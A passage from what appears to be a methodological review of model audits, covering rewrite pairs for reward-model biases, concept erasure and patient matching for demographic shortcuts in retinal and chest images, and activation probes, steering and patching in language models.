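|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel (reviews that do) | 4 | −0.018 | 0.000 |
| Helpfulness (helpful answers) | 8 | 0.038 | 0.001 |
| Length (short answers) | 5 | 0.026 | 0.001 |
| Length (long answers) | 4 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

The double rewrite removed an error for the vowels, but for helpfulness it removed most of the effect. An auditor who saw only the last column could not tell these cases apart and would have to read the rewrites.

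### Adding and cutting text

Length falls between these cases. In one example from ELI5, a collection of questions from people who want a simple explanation, GPT-4o lengthened a short list of the advantages of solid-state drives by adding explanations, then shortened it again. The final version kept some of the explanations, including that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. All five short ELI5 answers scored higher after the two rewrites than before, by 0.025 on average, although they were nominally short again. The single-rewrite estimate includes the value of the added information in the effect of length. The double-rewrite estimate excludes the value of whatever information survives, which is helpful if the auditor wants to know how the reward model responds to extra words alone.

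For a long answer, the double rewrite shortens first and then lengthens. Shortening removes details, and lengthening adds words but may not restore the same details. The double rewrite then compares a summary with a padded summary instead of comparing the original with a shorter version of it.

In both cases, adding and cutting may also have different side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example in which a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one. The longer version says that people "may experience" these benefits and recommends at least 30 minutes a day, so it contains a hedge and a fact that the short one lacks. Cutting tends to produce tighter sentences instead. Let H₁ be the average contribution of the side effects to the reward after lengthening, and H₀ the average after shortening. The double rewrite then estimates

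true effect + H₁ − H₀.

Suppose that length has no effect, but the tighter prose produced by cutting raises the reward by 0.011. The estimated effect of length is then −0.011, which wrongly suggests that the model penalizes length. One published answer, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, has this same estimate. The original scored 0.113, the longer version 0.127, and the version cut down again 0.138, so the estimate is 0.127 − 0.138 = −0.011. The single rewrite gives an effect of +0.013 for the same answer. These three scores are not enough to determine whether the model penalizes length or rewards tight prose.

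Neither further rewriting nor more responses would identify the true effect, because every lengthened version would still include H₁ and every shortened one H₀. An auditor can instead bound the difference between H₁ and H₀. If that difference is at most 0.005 in either direction and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.012, the true effect lies between 0.007 and 0.017. Counting typos, headings and hedges in both sets of rewrites can support such a bound, but only for the side effects the auditor thought to count.

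The rewriting instructions can also introduce an extra difference between versions. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make an answer vague by touching briefly on a wider range of points, then to make it specific again by going into more depth on the single most relevant point. The two versions therefore differ in coverage as well as vagueness. Their published prompt for removing list structure instead contains an instruction to remove agreeable language, as in their test of flattery. The mistake may be only in the appendix, but if they used this prompt in the experiment, the second rewrite had no instruction to remove the list.

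### Other ways to use the pairs

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests a suspected preference in both directions with single rewrites, adding the behaviour to the lower-reward response and removing it from the higher-reward one. If rewriting improved every text, additions would seem to work and removals would seem to fail, so requiring both to succeed guards against a general benefit from rewriting. For its most successful explanations of FsfairX, 65% of additions and 59% of removals changed the reward as predicted, and both did so in 48% of cases.

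Requiring a model to pass both tests does not separate features that are added and removed together, and neither does double rewriting. If adding statistics to a response also makes it longer, and removing them makes it shorter, a model that rewards only length will pass both tests for statistics.

An auditor could also compare the unhelpful rewrite of the answer about songs with a paraphrase of the original, a baseline that *Compared to What?* recommends. Both texts would be in GPT-4o's style, and the paraphrase would still contain the five titles. The auditor would not have to restore lost information, but would have to assume that paraphrasing has the same side effects as making an answer unhelpful.

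Shin and Sala use pairs to correct a panel of judges. They rewrite responses in ways that should not affect quality, such as changing the formatting or wordiness, and record how the judges' scores change together. Their method then gives less weight to the combinations of scores that changed most. They prove that the error in estimating these combinations is small if judge noise, systematic errors and sampling error are small compared with the judges' real response to the surface changes.

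In six tasks where judges gave numerical scores, this method had a lower average error than every competing method, improving on the best competitor by about 3% to 27%. It also achieved the highest accuracy in five of six tasks with two possible answers. But Shin and Sala compare each rewrite with the original, so a single rewrite's side effects enter the correction. If GPT-4o's habit of fixing typos is typical of these side effects, they could be harmless or even useful, since judges may react too strongly to typos. However, if a "more concise" rewrite drops a relevant fact, the method will treat the judges' proper response to the missing fact as a bias and give it less weight.

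## Separating a demographic shortcut from shared biology in medical images

Nobody can edit a retinal photograph to make the eye look ten years younger while leaving everything else unchanged, because age shows in many parts of the image at once. Auditors of medical models therefore often remove age from the model's internal features instead, a technique called concept erasure. If the model then detects a disease less accurately, they usually conclude that it was using age as a shortcut.

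Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. A model might treat old-looking eyes as glaucomatous, in which case it will wrongly flag healthy older patients. Alternatively, the signs of glaucoma may partly resemble the signs of age, so that removing information about age also removes evidence of the disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test to distinguish these explanations. The paper calls the second one "overlap", but this report uses "shared biology" to avoid confusion with the unrelated overlap condition for recorded data.

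### How concept erasure works

A foundation model is a large network trained on many images for general use. It turns each image into a feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and developers train a simple linear classifier on these vectors to detect a disease. To erase age, an auditor can subtract the average vector of patients under 60 from the average vector of older patients. The difference is a direction d in the feature space. With d scaled to length 1, the erased vector is

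x̃ = x − (x · d)d.

The two age groups now have the same average vector, which is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from predicting the age group better than a constant guess under the usual loss functions. *LEACE* (2023) also meets this condition, while changing the vectors as little as possible. An auditor can fit it on images of patients whose ages are known and then apply it to any other images.

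The choice of erasure method often matters less than the choice of what to erase. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two erasure methods remove the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions.

### Two explanations with the same loss

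Suppose two numbers describe each eye: u, a sign specific to glaucoma, and v, its position along the age direction. Both are one standard deviation higher on average in patients with glaucoma than in those without it. Within each group, u and v are independent and normally distributed, so the best linear classifier has an AUC of 0.84. The best classifier that uses only u has an AUC of 0.76.

There are two ways in which v could come to be higher in the patients with glaucoma. They may be older than the healthy ones, with no effect of the disease on v. Or the two groups may have the same ages, and the disease itself raises v. The features of sick and healthy patients have the same distributions either way, so erasing v costs 0.08 in both cases. For someone who sees only this loss, the two explanations are observationally equivalent. Comparing patients of the same age separates them:

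| | All patients, before erasure | All patients, after | Same age, before | Same age, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Shared biology | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

### A loss without any reliance

Erasing an attribute can lower accuracy even when the classifier doesn't use it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

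A perfect linear score would be 1 for every image with a pneumothorax and 0 for every other image, whether or not a tube is present. Its average would be 0.88 among images with a tube and 0.11 among the rest. After erasure, every linear score must have the same average in both groups, so no linear score can be perfect. A retrained classifier has to lower the scores of patients with a tube to make the averages equal.

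He and colleagues applied LEACE to features from RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. The AUC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and 73% of the loss came from comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without. They then erased only the directions that distinguish tube from no tube among patients with the same diagnosis, which reduced the loss from 0.176 to 0.042. Part of this improvement may come from leaving the tube available as a shortcut. However, the second method also better separated sick from healthy patients when neither had a tube (0.854 against 0.808).

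Methods that find the direction by training a classifier have a related problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to recognise an attribute may also use features of the main task when they help it separate the two groups by a wider margin, even if the attribute's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the classifier's direction then lowers accuracy on the main task, so they conclude that such a fall is not good evidence that the original model used the attribute.

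### Training models to encode more or less age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, propose a different test, called ShorT. They accept that age may legitimately affect a diagnosis, and define its effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They retrain the model many times, varying how strongly it encodes age, and check whether fairness changes too.

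Each network has a shared feature extractor and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. During training, the error in predicting age also adjusts the shared features. Brown and colleagues multiply this adjustment by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one makes them carry less. They used 25 factors and trained five networks with each.

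To measure how strongly each extractor encoded age, they froze it and trained a linear model to predict age from its features. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the average error was 11.9 years in ordinary networks, compared with 13.6 years from guessing the mean age and 6.4 years from a network trained only to predict age. They measured unfairness by how fast the true and false positive rates change with age. On this scale, 0.01 means a change of about 10.5% per decade of age.

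The table shows the rank correlation between unfairness and the error in predicting age. A negative value means networks with less information about age tended to be fairer, which Brown and colleagues take as the sign of a shortcut. They made the biased and balanced versions of the effusion data by leaving out some patients.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
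|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | close to zero | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

They also found that a model for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, used race as a shortcut. Some of the retrained cardiomegaly networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

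The effusion results show that a model can encode age without relying on it. Among networks that predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. Across its chest X-ray models, stronger encoding of age went with larger gaps in error rates between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for the label "no finding". But those models were trained on the same data with different settings, whereas the effusion comparison is between networks trained on different data. The amount of encoding may well track unfairness among models trained on one data set and still be useless for comparing models trained on different ones. The settings could also have changed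 encoding and fairness separately.

The acne result came from a model for skin photographs. Acne patients are much younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older people. Brown and colleagues found no clear pattern of shortcut learning and suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. This is possible, but the evidence for a difference between acne and effusion is weak, since the correlation of −0.177 for acne is not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion.

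ShorT cannot separate a shortcut from shared biology by itself. If healthy old eyes look somewhat glaucomatous, a model will produce more false positives among older patients even if its training data contain no association between age and glaucoma. Reducing the age information in the features might reduce those false positives, in which case ShorT would classify the model as using a shortcut. The comparison with balanced data is more informative. Once sick and healthy patients had similar ages, fairness no longer detectably depended on how strongly the model encoded age, as expected if that dependence came from the association between age and disease in the data.

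### Pairing sick and healthy patients

Sharma applies the same idea to erasure. The test starts with a linear classifier trained on the features of all patients, and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the average difference in features between the sexes, and between patients aged 60 or over and younger ones. Remove both directions, retrain the classifier and record the loss in AUC.
2. Pair each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Use each healthy patient only once.
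3. Train a new classifier on the pairs alone, compute the two directions again from the pairs, erase them, retrain and record the loss.
4. Reassign age and sex at random among the paired patients and erase the resulting directions. Do this 20 times and subtract the average loss from the loss in step 3. The remainder is the excess loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 20 different random pairings.

Matching is an identification strategy that removes the association between demographics and diagnosis by selecting patients, so a classifier trained on the pairs gains almost nothing from knowing age or sex. An accuracy loss that came from that association should disappear after matching, while one that came from shared biology should remain. The shuffling in step 4 is necessary because removing any two directions can lower accuracy. In an early layer of one chest X-ray model, erasing age and sex lowered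 accuracy by 0.023 after matching on age, and erasing shuffled demographics lowered it by 0.024.

Sharma infers shared biology if the excess loss averages at least 0.001 and is positive in at least 18 of the 20 pairings. If the excess loss is positive in 10 or fewer pairings, or its average is zero or less, a significant loss among all patients counts as a shortcut. Results in between are inconclusive.

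### Results for eyes and chests

Sharma tested three models on retinal photographs. RETFound and Dual-IFM were trained on such images, and DINOv2 was trained on ordinary photographs. The chest X-ray models were RAD-DINO and two sizes of DINOv2, abbreviated B and L. The table gives the loss from erasing age and sex among all patients, followed by the average excess loss after matching. The number in brackets is how many of the 20 pairings had a positive excess.

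| Condition and data | Model | Loss, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | 0.057 | −0.017 (1) | not run |
| | DINOv2 | 0.090 | −0.003 (8) | not run |
| | Dual-IFM | 0.032 | −0.010 (1) | not run |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | 0.022 | 0.008 (19) | 0.0003 (10) |
| | DINOv2 | 0.008 | −0.001 (9) | 0.0009 (10) |
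| | Dual-IFM | 0.021 | 0.003 (13) | −0.0005 (9) |
| Cardiomegaly | RAD-DINO | 0.016 | 0.002 (18) | −0.0005 (5) |
| | DINOv2-B | 0.026 | 0.006 (20) | 0.0000 (8) |
| | DINOv2-L | 0.023 | 0.008 (20) | 0.0002 (12) |
| Effusion | RAD-DINO | 0.013 | −0.0003 (2) | −0.0004 (1) |
| | DINOv2-B | 0.022 | 0.0004 (18) | 0.0004 (17) |
| | DINOv2-L | 0.016 | 0.0000 (9) | −0.0003 (2) |

The largest losses occurred on PAPILA, a dataset in which the healthy people are younger than the glaucoma patients. The losses disappeared after matching on age. There were only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex as well.

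Matching on age alone left a consistent excess for RETFound on ODIR-5K, a larger retinal collection, and for all three cardiomegaly models. Matching on sex as well removed the excess while barely reducing the number of pairs, so Sharma attributes it to a shortcut through sex. An auditor who matched only on age would have attributed it to shared biology.

Sharma concludes that a demographic shortcut best explains every loss in the table. By the stated rule, however, the results for DINOv2-L on cardiomegaly (12 positive pairings) and DINOv2-B on effusion (17 positive pairings) are inconclusive. Their excesses are so small that this hardly matters in practice.

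### Experiments with known answers

A test that never finds shared biology is informative only if it would detect shared biology when present. Sharma therefore altered real features and labels so that the right answer was known.

In one experiment, the glaucoma patients from ODIR-5K stayed the same but the healthy patients were younger, which widened the age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, the loss among all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the excess after age matching barely changed (0.006 and 0.005), so matching had removed the added association as intended.

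In another experiment, Sharma planted shared biology by shifting the features of every sick patient along the age direction. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess of 0.007 for glaucoma and 0.024 for cardiomegaly, and the excess was positive in all ten pairings. This was an easy case because the planted signal lay exactly along the direction the test erases. When Sharma instead made the diagnosis depend on the patient's position along that direction, the test detected nothing.

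The response was weak even in the easy case, glaucoma. The planted shift raised the loss among all patients from 0.022 to 0.125, but raised the matched excess only from −0.001 to 0.007. Sharma attributes this to the classifier rebuilding the erased signal from correlated directions. A classifier trained on all patients could do this too, so the size of the matched sample may also play a role. The test re-estimates the age direction from only 632 matched eyes, and an imprecise estimate will miss part of the planted signal. The response was indeed stronger for cardiomegaly, which has almost 3,000 matched images. PAPILA has only 158 matched eyes, so the test may have little power there.

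Sharma also planted diagnoses that depended on age purely as a shortcut. The test never misclassified them as shared biology with RETFound, but it did so in three of six attempts with DINOv2, with false excesses of up to 0.005. Sharma takes 0.005 as the smallest excess that the test can resolve. This limit comes from ODIR-5K and should not be applied to PAPILA, where the 95% interval for the loss on matched eyes ran from −0.029 to 0.033 in another layer of DINOv2.

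### A loss that vanishes for another reason

Matching also removes the kind of loss that He and colleagues describe. When glaucoma is equally common among older and younger patients, a perfect glaucoma score has the same average in both groups, so erasure no longer forces the classifier to lower anyone's score. A loss that disappears after matching is therefore evidence against shared biology, but it does not prove that the model uses a shortcut.

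On ODIR-5K, age and sex alone predict cataract with an AUC of 0.725, and the models reach about 0.97. Erasing age and sex lowers the models' AUC by 0.010 to 0.012, but this loss disappears in 307 age-matched pairs. Sharma describes cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut, yet the same pattern counts as a shortcut for glaucoma. A loss forced by the erasure itself would explain the cataract result even if the models don't rely on age.

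The PAPILA scores from before any erasure provide separate evidence. Among healthy eyes, glaucoma scores rise with age, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.30, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K. Erasure cannot have caused this, so it points to either a shortcut or shared biology, and the matched test counts against shared biology. An ophthalmologist blinded to scores and ages also examined the healthy eyes with the ten highest and ten lowest RETFound scores. The high-scoring group was 15 years older on average, but the cup-to-disc ratio, which doctors use to look for glaucoma, was similar in the two groups (0.35 and 0.37). The high-scoring images were also of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the scores.

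On this evidence, a shortcut is the best explanation for PAPILA, although the sample is too small to rule out some shared biology. A forced loss remains a serious alternative explanation for the smaller losses on the other data.

Whether relying on age is a fault also depends on where the model will be used. Sharma calls any use of the association between age and diagnosis a shortcut. But glaucoma is more common in older people, and Brown and colleagues note that using such information may be justified if the association also holds among the patients the model will serve. In PAPILA, the association partly reflects who was recruited as a healthy control, so a clinic should not expect it to be as strong.

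### Frozen features and finished models

Sharma trains a new linear classifier on frozen features for each set of patients, and another after each erasure, rather than testing classifiers that a hospital would use. The loss therefore measures how much the erased directions help a newly trained classifier, not how the output of a finished model would change if its features changed.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts the foundation model itself to the task, can greatly change how strongly the scores follow age. When Sharma fine-tuned part of RETFound on PAPILA, its AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.91, but the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15. An audit of the frozen features would have understated how strongly the fine-tuned PAPILA model's scores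 follow age.

One can audit a finished model without changing it by matching or resampling the test patients. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) built test sets with balanced race, age and disease prevalence. This removed part of the difference in error rates between groups, so that part came from the make-up of the original test set. Sharma compares a model's AUC on all patients with its AUC on age-matched patients. On PAPILA, the gap was 0.042 for the frozen features and about 0.10 after fine-tuning. Such a gap shows that age differences between patients help the model, but either a shortcut or shared biology could produce it.

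Matching can balance only recorded attributes, and these data do not record the camera or the X-ray machine. If older patients are more often photographed with a particular camera, and that camera also predicts glaucoma among people of the same age, the age direction will partly represent the camera. Erasing that direction will then remove information that helps predict glaucoma, even in matched pairs, and an auditor using the test would wrongly attribute the loss to shared biology. Sharma found no excess to explain, so this problem matters more for future audits that do find one.

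Linear erasure also leaves much of the information in place. After erasure, linear classifiers could no longer tell older from younger patients, but a small neural network still could. For RETFound on ODIR-5K, the network's AUC was 0.722 before LEACE and 0.721 after. He and colleagues report a similar result for chest tubes. Among patients with the same diagnosis, classifiers including a small neural network still detected the tube with an AUC of 0.771. A nonlinear disease classifier could therefore continue to use an attribute that an auditor believes has been removed. In the pneumothorax example, such a classifier lost only 0.021 after erasure, while the linear one lost 0.176, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the type of classifier.

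### Thirteen methods on the same features

If each test has its own weaknesses, an auditor might run many and look for agreement. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) provide software for this in *ShortKit-ML*. They applied 13 detection methods to features from chest X-ray models, using each to test for a shortcut through sex, age or race. The methods include linear probes, clustering, comparisons of error rates and checks on which examples are hard for a classifier to learn.

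On the CheXpert data, 6 to 8 of the 13 methods flagged sex as a shortcut, depending on the model, and 6 or 7 flagged age and race. But three of the 13 also flagged every artificial data set that contained no shortcut. Of the other 10, 3 to 5 flagged sex, and 3 or 4 flagged age and race. On a second collection, MIMIC-CXR, with the same three methods excluded, 2 or 3 flagged sex and 2 flagged age and race. A fourth method always raised a false alarm when the artificial data had 512 features, so it may also be unreliable on RAD-DINO, whose vectors have 768.

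In every model, each method gave the same verdict for age as for race. Cajas and colleagues explain that fixed thresholds can hide real differences between the two attributes. Linear probes flagged sex in most models but never age or race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that race is encoded more weakly or nonlinearly. That may be true of race, but the same reasoning would be doubtful for age, because Sharma predicted age well from RAD-DINO features with a linear model (R² of 0.85, on other chest X-rays). The probes more likely missed the age signal because of their threshold or the smaller sample.

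Even stronger agreement among the methods would not show that a model relies on a demographic attribute. Cajas and colleagues define a shortcut as information about the attribute that remains in the features among patients with the same diagnosis. Chest X-rays of healthy older people look different from those of healthy younger people, so almost any good description of a chest X-ray will meet this definition for age. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that finding such information does not establish reliance.

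## Interventions on a language model's internal activations

An auditor with white-box access can read a model's activations to see what the model encodes. The auditor can also overwrite them while the model is running, which can show what the model uses, provided the auditor knows what the new activations contain and how they affect the rest of the network.

### What an activation classifier measures

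An activation classifier, or linear probe, takes the activations h at some layer and learns weights w such that w · h is high when a feature is present and low when it is absent. The classifier doesn't depend on later layers, so it would be just as accurate if those layers didn't use the direction w.

The classifier may also be responding to something other than the feature. Model A ignores the hospital tag, yet its score predicts the tag with 90% accuracy because opacity and the tag are correlated. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, found the same problem in a skin-cancer model whose training images contained no microscope lens. They inserted a lens into some test images of melanoma, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. As the correlation grew, the lens's share of the classifiers' scores rose to as much as 12% across 18 artefacts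 and diagnoses.

Their own method divides the variance of a layer's activations among the concepts and the diagnosis, and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. It assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. The method greatly reduces false alarms from correlations in the audit data, but it still measures what a layer contains. If the model relies on the weaker of two correlated concepts, the method may assign their shared variance to the wrong one.

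### A direction that detects but does not control

Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model from Google, often invents an answer when asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the model's average activations on questions about invented things and on questions about real things. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUC 1.000). Adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, whereas refusals should have increased if the model used this direction to decide when to refuse.

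Galeone and colleagues also built a direction from the words that typically open a refusal. Its cosine with the detecting direction was −0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A second detecting direction, built from the words that open cautious answers, had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. This second detecting direction also separated the questions almost perfectly, but adding it lowered the share of invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

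Two nearly perfect detectors thus had opposite effects on the model's behaviour. Many directions can separate the same data, and a detector's accuracy does not show which of them, if any, the later layers use. An auditor who pushes a model along one direction that separates the data by hospital therefore cannot assume that the later layers use that direction.

The same direction in a model's activations can be used both to detect a behavior and to control it. Gemma normally puts formatting marks around data it writes in JSON. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that indicated whether Gemma was about to write these marks. Adding that direction to the activations removed the marks every time, while none of 100 random directions did so.

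Despite the failure with invented entities, the model may still use information about whether something exists, either from another direction or from a combination of several. In a small test, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, refused to answer about every invented entity, although its detecting and refusal directions were also nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.20).

### Scoring single neurons

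*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a neuron spurious score for vision models. The score compares a neuron's Grad-CAM heat map with a mask of the shortcut's location in the image, so a neuron that responds mainly to that region scores high.

This assumes someone can mark the shortcut, which is easy for a watermark but impossible for a difference in brightness across the whole image. It also assumes that the heat map correctly shows what drives the neuron, and that a neuron responds to either the shortcut or the core feature, but not both. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) concludes from experiments with pretrained networks that single neurons are most likely neither purely spurious nor purely legitimate, which casts doubt on the last assumption.

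Even a score that correctly describes what a neuron responds to does not show how much the output depends on that neuron. Reweighting the last layer can change this dependence without changing what earlier neurons respond to. Removing neurons is more informative. For ResNet-50, an image model, *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* reports that a linear classifier was significantly more accurate in the worst group when it used only the 50 neurons that focused least on the background. The other neurons had therefore harmed accuracy in that group. But this result compares separately trained classifiers, so it does not show how much a finished model relies on any one neuron.

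### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses a feature, by copying an internal state from one run of the model to another. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) provides a suitable pair of inputs. A question gives an object's mass and speed, mentions the floor area of the laboratory, and asks for the kinetic energy, which is 36 joules whatever the floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, answers correctly every time, but the log-probability of the right answer is 1.03 lower for a floor of 80 m² than for one of 10 m², so its probability falls by a factor of about 2.8.

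Language models of this kind consist of layers, each with several attention heads, which move information between words. Every head adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. To test one head, an auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the question with 10 m² and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the question with 80 m² and record the log-probability of the right answer.
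3. Run the 80 m² question again, but replace the head's output with the stored one and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the log-probabilities.

Suppose the log-probability is −0.50 with 10 m² and −1.53 with 80 m², and copying the head's output from the 10 m² run into the 80 m² run raises it to −1.01. The head then accounts for about half of the drop, at least in this direction of copying. The auditor can also copy in the opposite direction and measure how far the log-probability falls.

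### What a causal conclusion needs

Three conditions have to hold before an auditor can conclude that a component carries the model's reliance on a feature:

- The copied state differs from the original only in the intended feature.
- The network, once altered, is in a state that it could reach by itself.
- No other pathway compensates for the change or takes over the component's work.

The first condition again requires a clean edit to the input. If two X-rays differ in both the hospital tag and the machine that took them, the copied state may carry both differences. A closely matched pair helps, but the state may still contain several effects of one edit, such as changes in a number's size and in its resemblance to the answer.

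Interventions often produce internal states unlike those that occur when the model runs normally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural and altered states for three common kinds of intervention. All three produced states that differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ from one another, even when the model's behaviour changed as intended.

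A component's state can be copied in either direction between a run on the input with the feature and a run on the input without it. Let Y(x, m) be the output, where x is 1 if the rest of the network runs on the input with the feature, and m is 1 if the component's state comes from that input. Removing the component's contribution has the effect Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), and inserting it into the other run has the effect Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). These effects can differ greatly. If the component has a backup and either is enough to raise the output from 0 to 1, removal has an effect of 0 and insertion has an effect of 1. If raising the output requires both the component and another one, removal has an effect of 1 and insertion has an effect of 0.

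| | Component with a backup | Component with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Y(1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Y(0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removal | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of insertion | 1 | 0 |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses "interaction" to mean the effect of removing a component minus the effect of inserting it. The interaction is −1 for the component with a backup and +1 for the one with a partner. An auditor who only removes components will overlook the one with a backup, and an auditor who only inserts them will overlook the one with a partner.

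Researchers measured the effects of inserting an attention head's state and of removing the head in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. Inserting one head's state raised the score of the correct name over the wrong one by 2.575, more than for any other head, but removing the same head lowered it by only 0.294. Another head seemed nearly useless, with a removal effect of 0.05. After the researchers disabled the main group of heads that copy names, its removal effect rose to 0.31, so it had partly taken over their function.

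The interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's state moves, how far everything that bypasses it moves, and how strongly the later layers curve. Closely matched inputs keep the first two small. When the inputs differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, removal and insertion ranked GPT-2's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). The correlation was 0.509 with less similar inputs for the name task, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

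### Misleading numbers in physics questions

Mishra and colleagues wrote 155 families of physics questions like the one about kinetic energy. Each family has four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, and a computer algebra system proves that the detail cannot change the answer. They took one version as the base and recorded the largest drop in the log-probability of the right answer from the base to any of the other three. A family counts as sensitive if the drop is at least 0.5, meaning the probability falls by a factor of 1.65 or more. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32.

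The proof makes the core feature unusually clear, but the measure is the largest of three differences, which tends to be positive even if the model's confidence only fluctuates at random, and the study has no neutral change of wording for comparison. Some large drops are also in the probability of answers that the model would never give. In one family, about the torque on a lever, a nearby system has a torque of 6.9, close to the correct 6.928. Qwen gets all four versions wrong, and the log-probability of the right answer falls from −45.5 to −55.6, or from a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁴.

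To find where the sensitivity arises, Mishra and colleagues switched off attention heads in Qwen on 20 strongly sensitive families. In these, the irrelevant detail has the same unit as the answer. Their measure is

recovery = (original drop − drop after the intervention) / original drop.

A recovery of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the drop disappeared. Above 1, the drop becomes a rise, so the model is more confident with the misleading number than in the base version. Switching off head 11 in layer 16 gave an average recovery of 1.848, which would turn a drop of 2 into a rise of about 1.7. Switching off three more heads gave 1.870, or 0.969 when each family's recovery was capped at 1. The drop therefore disappeared in nearly all families, but the irrelevant number still affected the model's confidence.

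| Intervention | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Head 11 in layer 16 switched off | 1.848 |
| Head 11 in layer 15 switched off | 0.540 |
| Head 11 in layer 17 switched off | −0.049 |
| Knockout in layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Random changes of the same size in layer 16 | 0.021 |
| Activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |
| Activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Activations from a stable family with a misleading detail | 0.590 |
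| Full state copied at the last word of the question | 0.108 |

Random changes of this size do not usually remove the drop. Accuracy on 40 other families also barely changed (from 70.0% to 71.3%), so switching off the four heads did not simply damage the model. The low values for layers 15 and 17 do not show that the effect is confined to layer 16, because heads with the same number in different layers are unrelated components, and other heads in those layers might matter.

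The donor controls are also hard to interpret. The stable family's activations come from a question that contains a misleading detail but barely lowers the model's confidence. They produced 32% of head 11's recovery, and Mishra and colleagues attribute the other 68% specifically to sensitivity. This subtraction assumes that the two effects are additive, which may not hold if they interact. The unrelated donor's recovery of about zero rules out that any foreign activations would help. But if head 11 simply carried the misleading number forward, overwriting its output with one from an unrelated question should have removed that number too. Switching the head off may work partly by changing something else, such as the model's confidence in the base version, since the recovery depends only on the difference between versions.

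The effect carried over to five new families with an irrelevant quantity in a different unit. It mostly did not carry over to families that restate the same quantity in other units, and recovery was below 0.35 in four of those five. In Llama, the 95% interval for a similar intervention was −3.5 to 6.7, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

A classifier trained on the same model's layer 18 activations predicted which families were sensitive with an AUC of 0.760. When the researchers added the classifier's direction, at twice its usual scale, to the activations for 30 stable families, only 37% of them became sensitive. Another classifier, trained to tell which version of the detail a question contained, did barely better than chance (0.532), even though changing the version changed the model's output. The activations must have carried the difference in some form for the output to change,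 so a failed classifier does not show that a model ignores a feature.

### The right answer through the wrong pathway

An intervention may change the output as predicted by acting through a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. Nobody knows how often this happens in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

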